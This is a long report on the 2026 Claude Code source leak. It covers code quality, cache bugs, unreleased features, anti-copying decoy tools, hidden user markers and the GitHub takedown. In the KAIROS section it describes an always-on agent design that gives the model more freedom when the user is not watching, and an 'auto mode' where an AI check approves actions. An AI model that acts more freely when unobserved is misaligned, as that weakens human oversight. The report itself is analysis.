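Programmers try to keep functions, the blocks of code that each do a particular job, short enough for one person to read and test. AkitaOnRails would split any function longer than 50 lines, but one in a file called print.ts is 3,167 lines long. Its conditions and loops sit inside one another up to 12 levels deep, and anyone who changes the innermost line has to keep all of the outer ones in mind. Tech Trenches reports that the function has 486 branch points, places where the program can go one way or another.

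According to a Hacker News commenter, the function ran the agent's main loop, handled usage limits, logged in to Amazon's cloud service, loaded plugins, switched models and recovered from interruptions, among other things. The commenter thought the function should have been eight to ten modules, and Tech Trenches reports that nobody disagreed.

Some of the other published numbers were wrong. Tech Trenches repeats the claim that the engine has 46,000 lines, which is almost certainly its size in bytes, and seems to make the same mistake with two other files. Even the correct sizes are large, and AkitaOnRails lists a single file of 803,924 bytes and doubts that any human could review it with confidence.

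The most widely shared verdict came from a developer called kitze, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade the code. It got 6.5 out of 10 and the description "staff-engineer spaghetti", meaning tangled code of the kind a senior engineer writes, with a lot of attention to speed and measurement. One grade from one model is weak evidence, but AkitaOnRails found the description apt and blamed pressure to ship quickly without ever cleaning up the code.

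AkitaOnRails also concluded that Anthropic had apparently ignored basic practices such as testing at every step and reviewing code before committing it. The leak can't show this, because a source map covers the files that go into the finished program and would normally omit tests and any record of reviews. The long function does show that Anthropic's process didn't force anyone to break it up.

### The wasted API calls

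A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, Claude Code has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Compaction sometimes fails, and an earlier version of Claude Code kept retrying when it did.

According to a comment in the code dated 10 March 2026, compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in a row in one of them. The failures wasted about 250,000 API calls (requests to Anthropic's servers) a day. Three lines of code fixed the problem by turning compaction off for the rest of the session after three consecutive failures.

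The comment explains a fix, so Tech Trenches was wrong to write that somebody had documented the problem and then "shipped it anyway". Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, lists the fix, a limit of three attempts, under version 2.1.76. That version was released on 14 March, four days after the date in the comment and 17 days before the leak. Kim liked the comment because it recorded the data behind the fix alongside the code.

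Retrying forever is still an elementary mistake. Anthropic's first fix counted failures, so it did nothing when compaction succeeded but the conversation immediately filled up again. Anthropic added a check for that in version 2.1.89, on 1 April.

### What developers admired

Kim liked other parts of the code, including how it draws text in the terminal. The model's answers arrive a few characters at a time, and redrawing the whole terminal for each piece would be slow, so Claude Code borrows techniques from game engines. It stores characters compactly as numbers, merges cursor movements and drops instructions that undo each other. It also saves the widths of lines it has already measured, which, according to a comment in the code, cuts the number of measurements about fiftyfold.

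A Hacker News commenter quoted by Ludditus complained that Claude Code's interface "jumps all over the place" in long sessions and took several seconds to draw. Anthropic seems to have accepted there was a problem, since it added an optional flicker-free mode on 1 April.

Developers also admired how much of the design revolves around the cost of prompt caching. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Claude Code has to send the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's servers can store what they have already processed and reuse it if the new request begins with exactly the same text. After a small change near the beginning, none of the stored work beyond that point can be reused. *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* (2026) puts the price of reading a million tokens from the cache at $0.30, compared with $3.75 for writing them to the cache again.

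The code tracks 14 different things that can invalidate the cache and keeps several settings from doing so when a user switches them on and off. One function's name begins with "DANGEROUS" to warn programmers that anything they add there won't be cached. *Claude Code read its own source code* (2026), a newsletter, recommended running agents in parallel because they share the same cached setup, so eight agents don't cost eight times as much as one. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called the leak embarrassing for Anthropic but "somewhat educational" for people who build coding agents.

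### The token patch and the case for open code

Despite this care, the cache did not work properly for some customers. The Reddit user who had Codex patch the leaked source found that when people resumed an earlier session, Claude Code dropped its record of which tools it had already described to the model. The conversation no longer matched the stored version, so the servers had to process it again from the start.

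Anthropic confirmed this bug and released a fix. The company was still gathering information on 31 March, when PiunikaWeb (2026) covered reports of cache bugs. Cherny then acknowledged the resume bug on Reddit. Version 2.1.90, released on 1 April, fixed a "full prompt-cache miss" that occurred when customers with certain tools or custom agents resumed a session. The release notes trace the fault to version 2.1.69. *Claude Code --continue/--resume Prompt Cache Invalidation* (2026) attributes the bug it describes to a change to the same record of tools in the same version, so the bug Anthropic fixed is very probably the one from Reddit.

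The fix may not have been complete. On 8 April, Anthropic fixed another cause of cache misses after a resume, but the same article's test still found the problem in version 2.1.116. The test compared the first turn after a resume with an ordinary turn after an equally long pause, so the cache's normal expiry couldn't explain the difference. The share of text read from the cache was lower after a resume, by 56 percentage points when the pause was about four minutes and by 99 points when it was about 28 minutes. These results come from one setup, but the method is sound.

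Lydia Hallie of Anthropic wrote on 2 April that tighter limits at peak hours and larger sessions explained most of what users were noticing. She said the company had fixed a few bugs, but none of them "were over-charging you". *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* estimates that a full cache miss could make resuming a session cost up to 20 times as much as it should, which is hard to reconcile with her statement, at least for customers who resumed often. Cherny's estimate of a "<1% win" could still be right as an average across all users, but some people work mostly in old sessions. Willison (2026) had 11 open that he had left for an hour or more, and thought he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

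The episode supports Theo Browne's argument that outsiders would catch such bugs if the code were open. The resume bug had been in the product since at least 13 March, and Anthropic fixed it the day after the source leaked. The timing doesn't prove that the leak led to the fix, because Anthropic was already investigating the bug. In a video on 2 April, Browne went further and argued that keeping the code closed had done Anthropic more damage than opening it would, according to Theo's Takes (2026), an unofficial summary of his videos.

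But outsiders were also finding bugs without the source. *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* began when a developer's $200-a-month plan ran out in about 70 minutes. The developer found in their logs that only 36% of the text was coming from the cache, when more than 90% should have been. They then recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, which anyone can do with a closed program.

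Kolkov (2026), in *We Reverse-Engineered 12 Versions of Claude Code*, had also worked out much of what was wrong before the leak and used the source mainly to check his claims. He complained that Anthropic wasn't listening. He had asked for help 17 times, and when version 2.1.89 came out he found that it fixed none of his problems with the way answers stream in. On 9 and 13 April, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles stalled answers, without giving a reason in the release notes. Tech Trenches cites an estimate that bots had closed between 49% and 71% of the 26,792 closed reports on Claude Code's public issue tracker. If that is right, opening the code would lead to better bug reports but wouldn't make anyone at Anthropic read them. It would, however, let customers repair their own copies, as the Reddit user did.

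### Whether AI is to blame for the mess

Cherny's December statement covered only his own work. A month later, an Anthropic spokesperson said Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). By June, Cherny was telling a conference that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code" (Fortune, 2026). Critics tended to apply the 100% figure to the whole program, and some asked whether Anthropic could own the copyright.

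The leaked files contain no history, so nobody outside the company can tell who wrote a given line or when. If the 90% figure is roughly right, Claude probably wrote much of the long function, but that wouldn't show that the function is long because an AI wrote it.

Large programs written by people have the same faults. In the Hacker News thread *The cult of vibe coding is dogfooding run amok* (drob518, 2026), the commenter tombert said that much of the handwritten code he had seen at big companies and startups was shocking, mostly because deadlines left no time for a second draft. A fair test would compare Claude Code with a similar program that people had written by hand under the same pressure. OpenAI's Codex is the obvious candidate, but it may not be handwritten either, since at least one OpenAI researcher says that AI now writes all of his code.

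The thread was about *The Cult Of Vibe Coding Is Insane*, an essay by Bram Cohen, the creator of the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. Cohen thought the code was bad, but he blamed the team rather than AI. He thought the team was so devoted to using its own product that it refused to look at the code the product wrote. As an example, he pointed to the many things in Claude Code that exist as both agents and tools, which anyone reading the code could notice. He argued that AI is very good at cleaning up such a mess once a person points it out. He had also spent that week angry at a library that people had written without AI.

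This is the most convincing of the explanations, but Cohen was guessing about how the team works. Tech Trenches quotes a commenter who said the team sees no point in reviewing AI-generated code, but this is hearsay. Cherny's own numbers are also inconclusive. He added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000 in those thirty days, so he was replacing a lot of old code, but the new code wasn't necessarily tidier.

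Other commenters disagreed with the critics and thought the leak proved that a product could break all the traditional rules and still be hugely popular. Fabisevich (2026), in *The Claude Code Leak*, called the code "garbage" but pointed out that it was earning billions of dollars a year. However, revenue is a poor measure of code quality because many customers are paying for the model behind the product. Customers also noticed problems with the code itself when a bug used up their allowance.

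The more serious worry in the thread was about the future. One commenter observed that people can only write bad code as fast as they can type, while AI has no such limit. Another, pron, said that code from unsupervised agents eventually reaches a state where every fix causes a new bug and neither people nor agents can rescue it. Claude Code hadn't reached that point in April, when Anthropic was releasing several versions a week, some with dozens of fixes, though a few of those fixes repaired damage from earlier releases. Later that month the company blamed its own engineering missteps for a monthlong decline in Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Willison explains that in one case something that should have happened once in a session happened on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

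## Unreleased features and defences against copying

The leaked code also contained unreleased features behind feature flags, which are switches that keep a feature off until Anthropic enables it. Axios reported dozens of these flags and, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, wrote that the features behind them appeared fully built. *Inside Claude Code* more cautiously treated the features as unfinished work that might appear in a later release. Many readers still took the flags for a product roadmap, and enough time has now passed to check them against later releases.

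### KAIROS

Claude Code normally waits for the user to type something. KAIROS would keep it running between messages, and several people on Hacker News thought that revealing this feature hurt Anthropic more than losing the code did. Claude Code Internals' *Proactive Mode (KAIROS)*, a guide based on the source, explains that the harness regularly sends the model a signal called a tick, and the model decides each time whether to do anything. The model is instructed to lean toward acting. Another guide, *KAIROS*, describes several parts with their own flags, including push notifications and a way to react to GitHub events.

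Running an agent like KAIROS costs money even when nothing is happening, so KAIROS gives the model a tool for sleeping between ticks. *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent*, a blog post about Claude Code's architecture, points out that the prompt cache expires after five minutes, so the model must process the conversation again after a longer sleep. KAIROS also checks whether the user is looking at the terminal, and gives the model more freedom when the user is away.

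Anthropic does not appear to have released KAIROS by December 2026, though the evidence is thin. The undated Claude Code Internals says standard versions leave the flag off, and the blog post calls KAIROS's status unconfirmed. Customers might not like KAIROS much. In a 2025 experiment by Chi and colleagues, cited in the same post, an AI that offered unprompted help raised task completion by 12–18%, but users' preference for it fell to 47% in the version that made suggestions most often.

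Anthropic has taken smaller steps in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), Claude Code sessions can now message each other, and "auto mode" has become the default. In auto mode, a separate AI check determines whether an action is safe enough to run without asking the user. KAIROS would need something similar, because an agent that keeps stopping for permission can't do much while its user is away.

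### Dreaming, the pet and the codenames

The leak also revealed autoDream, which tidies up the notes Claude Code keeps between sessions. Over time these notes fill up with duplicates, outdated facts and contradictions. autoDream has the model read through them, look for facts that have changed, merge or delete entries and shorten the index.

Auto dream was less of a secret than the coverage suggested. *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) described it on 26 March, five days before the leak. On 29 March, *Claude Code /dream* (2026) listed the steps and the conditions for an automatic run (24 hours and five sessions), and noted that a feature flag still kept the automatic version off for most users.

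In May, Anthropic released a feature called "dreaming", but in a different product. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces it as a research preview for developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform. It does more than tidy one user's notes, because it looks for mistakes and preferences that recur across many agents. Anthropic's page is dated 19 May, but SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch on 6 May, so the earlier date is probably right.

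BUDDY, the virtual pet, reached customers the day after the leak. GraphScope's *Dissecting Claude Code* (2026) found that each pet had a rarity, from common (60%) to legendary (1%), and scores for debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark. The feature was gone within ten days. *How to Keep Your Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), from the fan site Claude Buddy Checker, reports that Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.97, called it an April Fools' feature and closed users' complaints as "not planned".

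Axios listed one feature on the supposed roadmap that customers already had, as it noted: the ability to control Claude Code from a phone or another browser. That feature has lasted better than the pet, and release notes from Anthropic (2026) show the company still adding remote-control options in November.

The model codenames were less useful for prediction. InfoQ linked Capybara to a variant of Claude 4.6 and Fennec to a variant of Opus 4.6, and *Inside Claude Code* mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat. A competitor who sees a codename learns that a model exists, but learns little about what it can do and nothing about its price or release date.

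The leak was a better guide to Anthropic's direction than to its specific products. Axios identified longer autonomous tasks, deeper memory and collaboration between agents, and Anthropic had released something in each area by August. But a competitor who planned around the flags would have prepared for a pet feature that lasted less than two weeks and an always-on agent that doesn't seem to have been released.

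### Decoy tools

Two other parts of the code protected Anthropic's business. One was meant to counter distillation, in which a company trains one AI model on the outputs of another. A competitor could do this by recording the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers.

That traffic includes tool definitions, which give the name of each tool, what it does and what information it needs. When a certain feature flag is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's servers to add definitions of tools that don't exist. A model trained on the recordings could learn to call these imaginary tools. Another measure gave anyone recording the traffic only summaries of what the model wrote between tool calls, but it was on only for Anthropic's staff.

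Readers probably saw this as sensible protection or unfair competition depending on what they already thought of distillation. The decoys were aimed at people who record the traffic and train on it, so customers who only wanted help with code had much less reason to object. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell from the leak how well the decoys worked, because the servers choose and insert them. They were presumably less effective after the leak, since people now knew to look for them.

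### The OpenCode dispute

The other measure checked that requests came from the genuine Claude Code. Before a request leaves the user's computer, a part of the program below the JavaScript code fills in a short value computed for that request. Anthropic's servers can check the value to distinguish Claude Code from imitations. The leaked files don't show whether the servers rejected requests that failed the check or only recorded them.

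This check may have drawn more attention because it came to light about ten days after Anthropic's legal threats to OpenCode. OpenCode, an open-source tool that works with models from many companies, had let people log in with their Claude subscriptions, which cost a fixed amount a month. Developers who connect their own software to Claude normally pay for every token, so a heavy user could get Opus through OpenCode for much less. OpenCode removed the login after the threats. The leak then showed that Anthropic had also built a technical way to enforce its rule against using subscriptions in outside tools.

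Anthropic had a reasonable commercial case. It can offer a subscription at a lower price if it controls the program that uses it, and it had worked hard to keep Claude Code's requests cheap to process. A customer could reply that subscriptions already have usage limits, so it shouldn't matter which program uses up the allowance. The objection is fair if both programs cost Anthropic about the same to serve, but only Anthropic has the figures to show whether they do.

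OpenCode kept growing after the dispute, and developers stayed interested even though it could no longer offer the Claude login. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which studies eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode had about 184,000 GitHub stars in July and calls it the most-starred dedicated coding agent.

### The hidden markers

Anthropic's efforts to prevent copying caused a second argument in the summer. On 30 June, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 reported that Claude Code was secretly marking some users' requests. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026) says the user had been searching the program for a way to restore a disabled feature, and that the developer Thereallo independently reached the same conclusions that day.

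The markers were in the sentence that gives the model the date in every Claude Code session, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30". If the computer used a Chinese time zone, the hyphens in the date became slashes. The apostrophe in "Today's" could also change to one of three characters that look almost identical, depending on whether the user's requests went through a server with a Chinese address, one linked to a Chinese AI lab, or both.

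IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) reports that the program compared addresses with a list of 147 entries, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and many services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic had disguised the list in the code and never mentioned the feature in its release notes. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) reports that the program checked the time zone only after finding that the user had redirected requests through another server. If so, customers who connected directly to Anthropic were unaffected.

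Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed the feature on X. He called it an experiment from March meant to counter account resale and distillation, and said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the feature. Anthropic removed it in the next day or so. 屠 noted that Shihipar did not dispute the technical findings or explain why the company had kept the feature secret.

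His March date is slightly odd, because LegitMichel777 traced the markers to version 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April, three versions after the one that leaked. Thousands of people had looked through the leaked source by then, and somebody would probably have noticed a list of Chinese companies in it. The experiment may have started in March in some other form.

Thereallo (2026) thought the purpose made sense and wrote that this was "not a malicious feature", but found the method weird. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, reported stronger complaints of spying and of a "serious breach of user trust". Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote that people who give a coding assistant access to their files expect bugs and perhaps some collection of usage data, but not a hidden channel. The OECD added the case to a public database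 of AI incidents as *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026).

Anthropic had reason to worry about distillation. Two weeks earlier it had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of copying its models on a massive scale, as *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) points out. Secrecy was also practical, because a marker is less useful once resellers know about it. But a time zone is poor evidence of wrongdoing. A programmer in Shanghai whose employer routes traffic through its own server would also have received a marker, and could not have known or objected. Anthropic could have told customers that it checks for resellers without saying how.

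### Did the leak help competitors?

People who thought the leak was serious stressed how much others could learn from it. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ called the source "a reference manual for how to design an LLM-based agent". Skeptics answered that the prompts and compressed code were already available and that some competing tools were open source.

There is good evidence that the prompts were available. Zechner (2025, *cchistory*) built a tool in August 2025 that collected the prompts and tool definitions from successive versions of Claude Code and showed what had changed. Determined people could also read the compressed code, since the two who found the hidden markers worked without a leaked copy of that version. Axios reports that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice over earlier reverse engineering, so the company knew people were doing it.

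The leak made it much easier to learn how Claude Code works. This probably helped small developers more than Anthropic's largest competitors, which already had working harnesses and the resources to reverse-engineer the program.

Competitors copied parts of Claude Code in the following months. Barbaste and colleagues compared several agents' code from April and July and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, which let users run their own commands at certain points in the agent's work. Codex could also import Claude Code's sessions and settings, and another agent, OpenHands, could read its plugins. They could have done all of this without the leak, because users write hooks and plugins themselves, so the format has to be public, and an importer needs only the files on a user's computer.

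The argument that competitors' tools were already open has weakened. Google developed Gemini CLI in public, but in May it announced a move to a closed program, Antigravity CLI, and in June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers. Google evidently thought a harness was worth keeping private, even though anyone could already read Anthropic's.

It is also uncertain how much a copied harness improves an agent. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of roughly 100 lines, reportedly fixed at least 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made from real GitHub problems, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues removed these scores from their main comparison because developers had measured them with different models at different times. The scores therefore don't establish which harness is better, but they do show that a competitor doesn't need half a million lines of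 code to fix bugs. Most of the extra code in large harnesses deals with safety, convenience and customization, which are the areas where others could learn most from the leak.

### The 1.6% claim

The best-known statistic about the code is that only 1.6% of it is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is "operational infrastructure". In June the news site Semafor quoted these figures from an April research paper and argued that AI models were becoming less important than the software around them.

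The 1.6% figure appears in *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) but did not originate there. Greyling's *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI* reproduces the paper's wording, which attributes the figure to a "community analysis of the extracted source". *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent* labels it a "Tier C estimate". This caution disappeared as the claim spread, starting with the paper's own project page, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, which states the figure as fact.

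The number depends heavily on what one counts. James' Growth Diary, in *Mapping Claude Code*, estimates that about 5% of the code calls the model directly. That is roughly 25,600 of the program's 512,000 lines, compared with the better-known figure of 8,200. Line counts can also understate the effect of instructions written in ordinary English. Claude Code coordinates teams of agents largely through a prompt, and a single sentence in that prompt can affect the result more than thousands of lines of code that draw menus.

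A high share of supporting code is normal. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three fifths of OpenCode's non-test code belongs to its user interfaces and developer kits.

Even if the count were perfect, it would not support Semafor's conclusion, because the percentage describes how Anthropic's programmers divided their work and leaves out the AI model itself. Fluid Attacks, a security company, described the popular version of the claim, that "98% of Claude Code is not AI", as directionally right but potentially misleading. The blog post objects that the same harness would collapse with a weaker model.

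### What researchers did with the code

Liu and colleagues used the leaked version to describe the whole program. They found that most of the code is in the systems around the central loop, including seven permission modes and five successive ways to shorten a long conversation. They also compared it with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and concluded that the two differ largely because people use them in different settings. For example, Claude Code checks each action separately, while OpenClaw mainly controls who can access it.

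Amplifying asked a narrower question, whether Claude Code favors particular companies. Its researchers searched the source for company names and found special treatment in seven parts of the program. For instance, Claude Code displays results from some companies' services neatly but shows those from competitors as raw data. Amplifying was also unusually open about where the code came from, stating that it still belonged to Anthropic and that Amplifying would not host a copy. In their summary, Liu and colleagues describe the source only as "publicly available", which is true but leaves out that Anthropic had published it by accident.

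The study by Barbaste and colleagues is the broadest. They read the source of eleven agents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and describe their copy of Claude Code as a "circulated source snapshot" from March 2026. None of the eleven was built on a general-purpose framework for building AI agents, such as LangChain. None used embeddings, which represent text as numbers so that a program can search by meaning, to find relevant code. The agents relied on simpler methods, such as searching for exact words. Including the leading commercial products makes these results more convincing, because well-funded companies might have built theirs differently.

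The leaked copy helped the researchers but also limited their comparison. They had code from both April and July for most of the other agents, but the newest Claude Code source they could get was the March snapshot. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, which they warn may differ from what they describe. Their comparison therefore shows competitors becoming more like Claude Code, but not how Claude Code itself was changing.

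Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) took the opposite approach and covered 13 agents, all open source. It left out Claude Code, one of the most widely used products in the field, because Anthropic had not published the code. Its main finding is that agents combine a few basic kinds of loop, such as trying a fix, testing it and repairing it, and don't fall into neat types. Rombaut ties each observation to an exact version of the code, which any reader can open and check, while readers of the larger study need a leaked copy to check its claims about Claude Code. But Rombaut's selection leans toward research tools.

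Researchers could study some questions about harnesses without the leaked code. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines the term and applies it to Claude Code using Anthropic's public documentation. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether harnesses improve over time by running 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, an open tool, on 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. The later versions did not fix significantly more bugs, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small improvement, though the increase in token use is hard to dismiss. The leak could not have supported an experiment like this, because it included only one version of Claude Code.

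## The GitHub copies and the takedown of 8,100 repositories

Anthropic began removing copies of the leaked Claude Code source from GitHub on the day of the leak, but researchers were still working from a copy in the summer. People mostly remember the effort for a mistake in which GitHub, responding to a single notice from Anthropic, disabled about 8,100 repositories, including many with no leaked code. Anthropic withdrew the notice for nearly all of them the next day.

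### The mirrors and their forks

Several mirrors appeared on GitHub within hours of Chaofan Shou's post, and BeyondMachines counted about 1,900 forks of them. Virtual Uncle (2026) identified two of the mirrors, nirholas/claude-code and instructkr/claude-code. Anthropic's lawyers targeted the nirholas mirror. The instructkr account soon hosted claw-code, a Python rewrite by the Korean developer Sigrid Jin.

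Later fork counts were much larger. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reported over 41,500 forks by the time Anthropic withdrew the npm package, close to the figure in *Inside Claude Code*. The Hacker News reported 82,000, and Natural 20's *Claude Code Got Cloned in 2 Hours* reported 102,000.

| Count | When | What it probably covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
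| 1,900 forks | 31 March, within hours | Several mirrors | BeyondMachines |
| Over 41,500 forks | 31 March, around the withdrawal of the package | Mostly Jin's repository | wshoffner.dev |
| About 8,100 repositories | 31 March or 1 April | The network containing the nirholas mirror | PiunikaWeb |
| 82,000 forks | About 1 April | Jin's repository | The Hacker News |
| 102,000 forks | Within 48 hours of its launch | Jin's repository, by then claw-code | Natural 20 |

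Neither of the two most quoted figures, 41,500 and 82,000, can be the number of forks of the nirholas mirror, which was part of a network of only about 8,100 repositories when GitHub acted on Anthropic's notice. Kilo attributes the 82,000 to "the main GitHub mirror" before the takedown, while The Hacker News wrote that the repository in question was still online.

The Hacker News's figure of 84,000 stars fits Jin's repository much better, because it falls between the 50,000 stars the repository reportedly reached in two hours and the 105,000 it had when Kilo wrote on 1 April. The date fits too. The Hacker News updated its story on 3 April, but its figures are probably from about 1 April, because it gives 28.8 million views for Shou's post, fewer than Kilo did. The 41,500 figure is less certain, because its sources don't name a repository and may have added up several.

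Jin appears to have replaced the leaked files with the rewrite inside the same repository. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that a disclaimer there describes the project as "now centred on Python source rather than the exposed TypeScript snapshot". Early forks would therefore contain Anthropic's code, and later ones Jin's. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the 82,000 forks indicate interest in the repository but not how many people got Claude Code's source.

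Other copies were outside GitHub's control. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reports one on a decentralized code-hosting service, where ordinary legal notices have little effect. A reader of Kilo's timeline commented that somebody had submitted the leaked code to Anthropic's own public repository as a pull request, and that the files were still readable there after the request was closed. The reader also warned that nobody could guarantee that any of these copies were authentic.

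### How GitHub handles a takedown notice

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users upload, as long as they remove infringing material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. According to GitHub's takedown policy, a host without that protection can owe up to $150,000 in damages for a single claim. GitHub therefore has a much stronger incentive to act on a notice than to question it.

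On GitHub's takedown form, the claimant must identify the original work and the files or repositories they say infringe it, and state whether the work has an open-source license. They must also declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and confirm that they have considered fair use, the copying that US law allows without permission. They swear under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate and that they own the copyright or may act for the owner. GitHub checks that the notice meets these requirements but leaves the merits of the claim to the two sides and their lawyers.

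If a complaint is about particular files, GitHub gives the repository's owner about one business day to remove them. If it is about the whole repository, GitHub disables the repository without giving the owner that time. An owner who thinks the takedown was a mistake can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court.

Forks complicate takedowns because each one belongs to a different user. GitHub used to disable all of a repository's forks automatically along with the original. In October 2014, *A Better DMCA Process* announced that GitHub would stop doing so, since a fork may differ greatly from its parent. From then on, claimants had to investigate and name each fork, and GitHub would split the network of forks to spare those they hadn't named.

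The current policy keeps that principle but makes an exception for fork networks of more than 100 repositories, which would be hard to review in full. A claimant can swear that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of the forks are "infringing to the same extent as ...". GitHub may then disable the whole network, including forks that neither it nor the claimant has reviewed.

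### What Anthropic asked for and what GitHub disabled

GitHub received the notice late on Tuesday, 31 March, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of an Ars Technica report. In the notice, Anthropic named the nirholas mirror and 96 of its forks. Its lawyer claimed that the entire repository was infringing, so the owner got no one-day grace period, and that most of the forks infringed to the same extent, according to PiunikaWeb. Because of the second claim, the exception for large networks applied, and GitHub disabled an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", according to PCMag text reproduced in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

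One developer whose mirror disappeared posted, "anthropic lawyers just woke up and taking down my repository." Others were puzzled because they had never copied the leaked code, and someone replying to their complaints compared the notices to "a parking ticket for using a public sidewalk". Danila Poyarkov had only forked Anthropic's own public GitHub repository. Daniel San received a notice about his fork of the same repository, though the fork contained only skills (reusable instructions for Claude), examples and documentation. Theo Browne, who had been urging Anthropic to open its code, lost a fork in which he had edited one skill for a pull request.

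An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that the nirholas mirror was in a fork network connected to the company's public Claude Code repository, and that "the takedown reached more repositories than intended" (*Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos*, 2026). The spokesperson did not say how the connection arose. Most likely, somebody had forked the public repository and then added the leaked files to the fork. GitHub would still have placed that fork in the same network as every other fork of the public repository, even if the others contained none of the leaked files.

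Early reports of the takedown were misleading. The Wall Street Journal described the removed repositories as more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the source code, but an unknown number of them were not infringing. GigaLaw reproduced that passage under the headline *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*, but a single notice led to all 8,100 removals.

On 1 April, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the mirror and the 96 forks it had listed, and GitHub restored the rest. That left 97 of the roughly 8,100 repositories offline, or about 1.2%. People were still forking the mirror when Anthropic drew up its list, so some newer forks with the leaked code were probably restored along with the legitimate repositories.

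Boris Cherny wrote on X that the takedown of legitimate forks "was not intentional" and that Anthropic had been working with GitHub to fix it. His colleague Thariq Shihipar called it "a communication mistake", according to Briefly. Because of the retraction, the affected developers did not have to send counter notices and wait another 10 to 14 days for their forks to come back online.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, was not satisfied and called the incident DMCA abuse. He said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file a takedown for something that doesn't infringe copyright. He was right to object, but his legal claim is too strong if Cherny's account is true. US law makes a claimant liable for damages over a false notice when it knowingly misrepresents that something infringes, and an honest mistake doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic also hadn't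 named any of the three developers' forks, as far as the reports show. It made a general statement that GitHub then applied to them.

### The notice Anthropic sent in 2025

Claude Code's source had first been exposed a year earlier, in February 2025, revealing how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then sent a notice against a mirror called dnakov/claude-code, which GitHub (2025) published under the date of 10 March. GitHub had returned an earlier version to Anthropic for changes. The final version made the same general statement about "all or most of the forks", and GitHub disabled the entire network of 438 repositories.

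The main difference is the share of the network that Anthropic listed. In 2025 it listed about 190 forks, more than two fifths of the total. In 2026 it listed 96, from a network more than 18 times as large.

A short list could still have supported the claim that most forks infringed if Anthropic had chosen the forks at random. But if a large share of the network consisted of harmless forks of the public repository, a random sample of 96 would almost certainly have included some. Anthropic kept all 96 on its list after the retraction, so it evidently still believed that every one infringed. Either it looked only at forks of the mirror, or it found harmless forks and left them off, in which case it should not have sworn that most forks infringed. The first is more likely and fits Shihipar's explanation, since Anthropic may have meant the forks of the mirror while GitHub applied the statement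 to everything connected to it.

Another notice Anthropic sent at the same time in 2025 shows a more careful way to deal with forks. It targeted OpenAGI, a coding assistant built from Claude Code's extracted source with the login removed. Anthropic named 11 forks, which GitHub (2025) recorded as all the forks known at the time. GitHub still disabled the entire network of 15 repositories, but at most three of them were missing from Anthropic's list. Listing every fork would have taken far longer in 2026 because people were making new copies so quickly. But Anthropic could have listed the forks of the mirror that it had checked and sent further notices as it found more.

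### Whether the notice or the procedure was to blame

Anthropic bears most of the responsibility. If it had sent only its list, GitHub would have disabled 97 repositories. GitHub disabled the other 8,000 or so because of the sworn sentence, and Anthropic had known since 2025 what effect that sentence could have. If the mirror was a fork of Anthropic's own repository, the company's lawyers could easily have found out, because GitHub shows a fork's source repository under its name.

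GitHub made the mistake much larger than it had to be. Under its policy, GitHub "may consider" disabling a large network, so it could have refused or asked questions first. It could see that the network included the claimant's own public project, which should have been a warning. GitHub could then have separated the mirror and its forks from the rest, as it had promised in 2014 to do for networks with unnamed forks.

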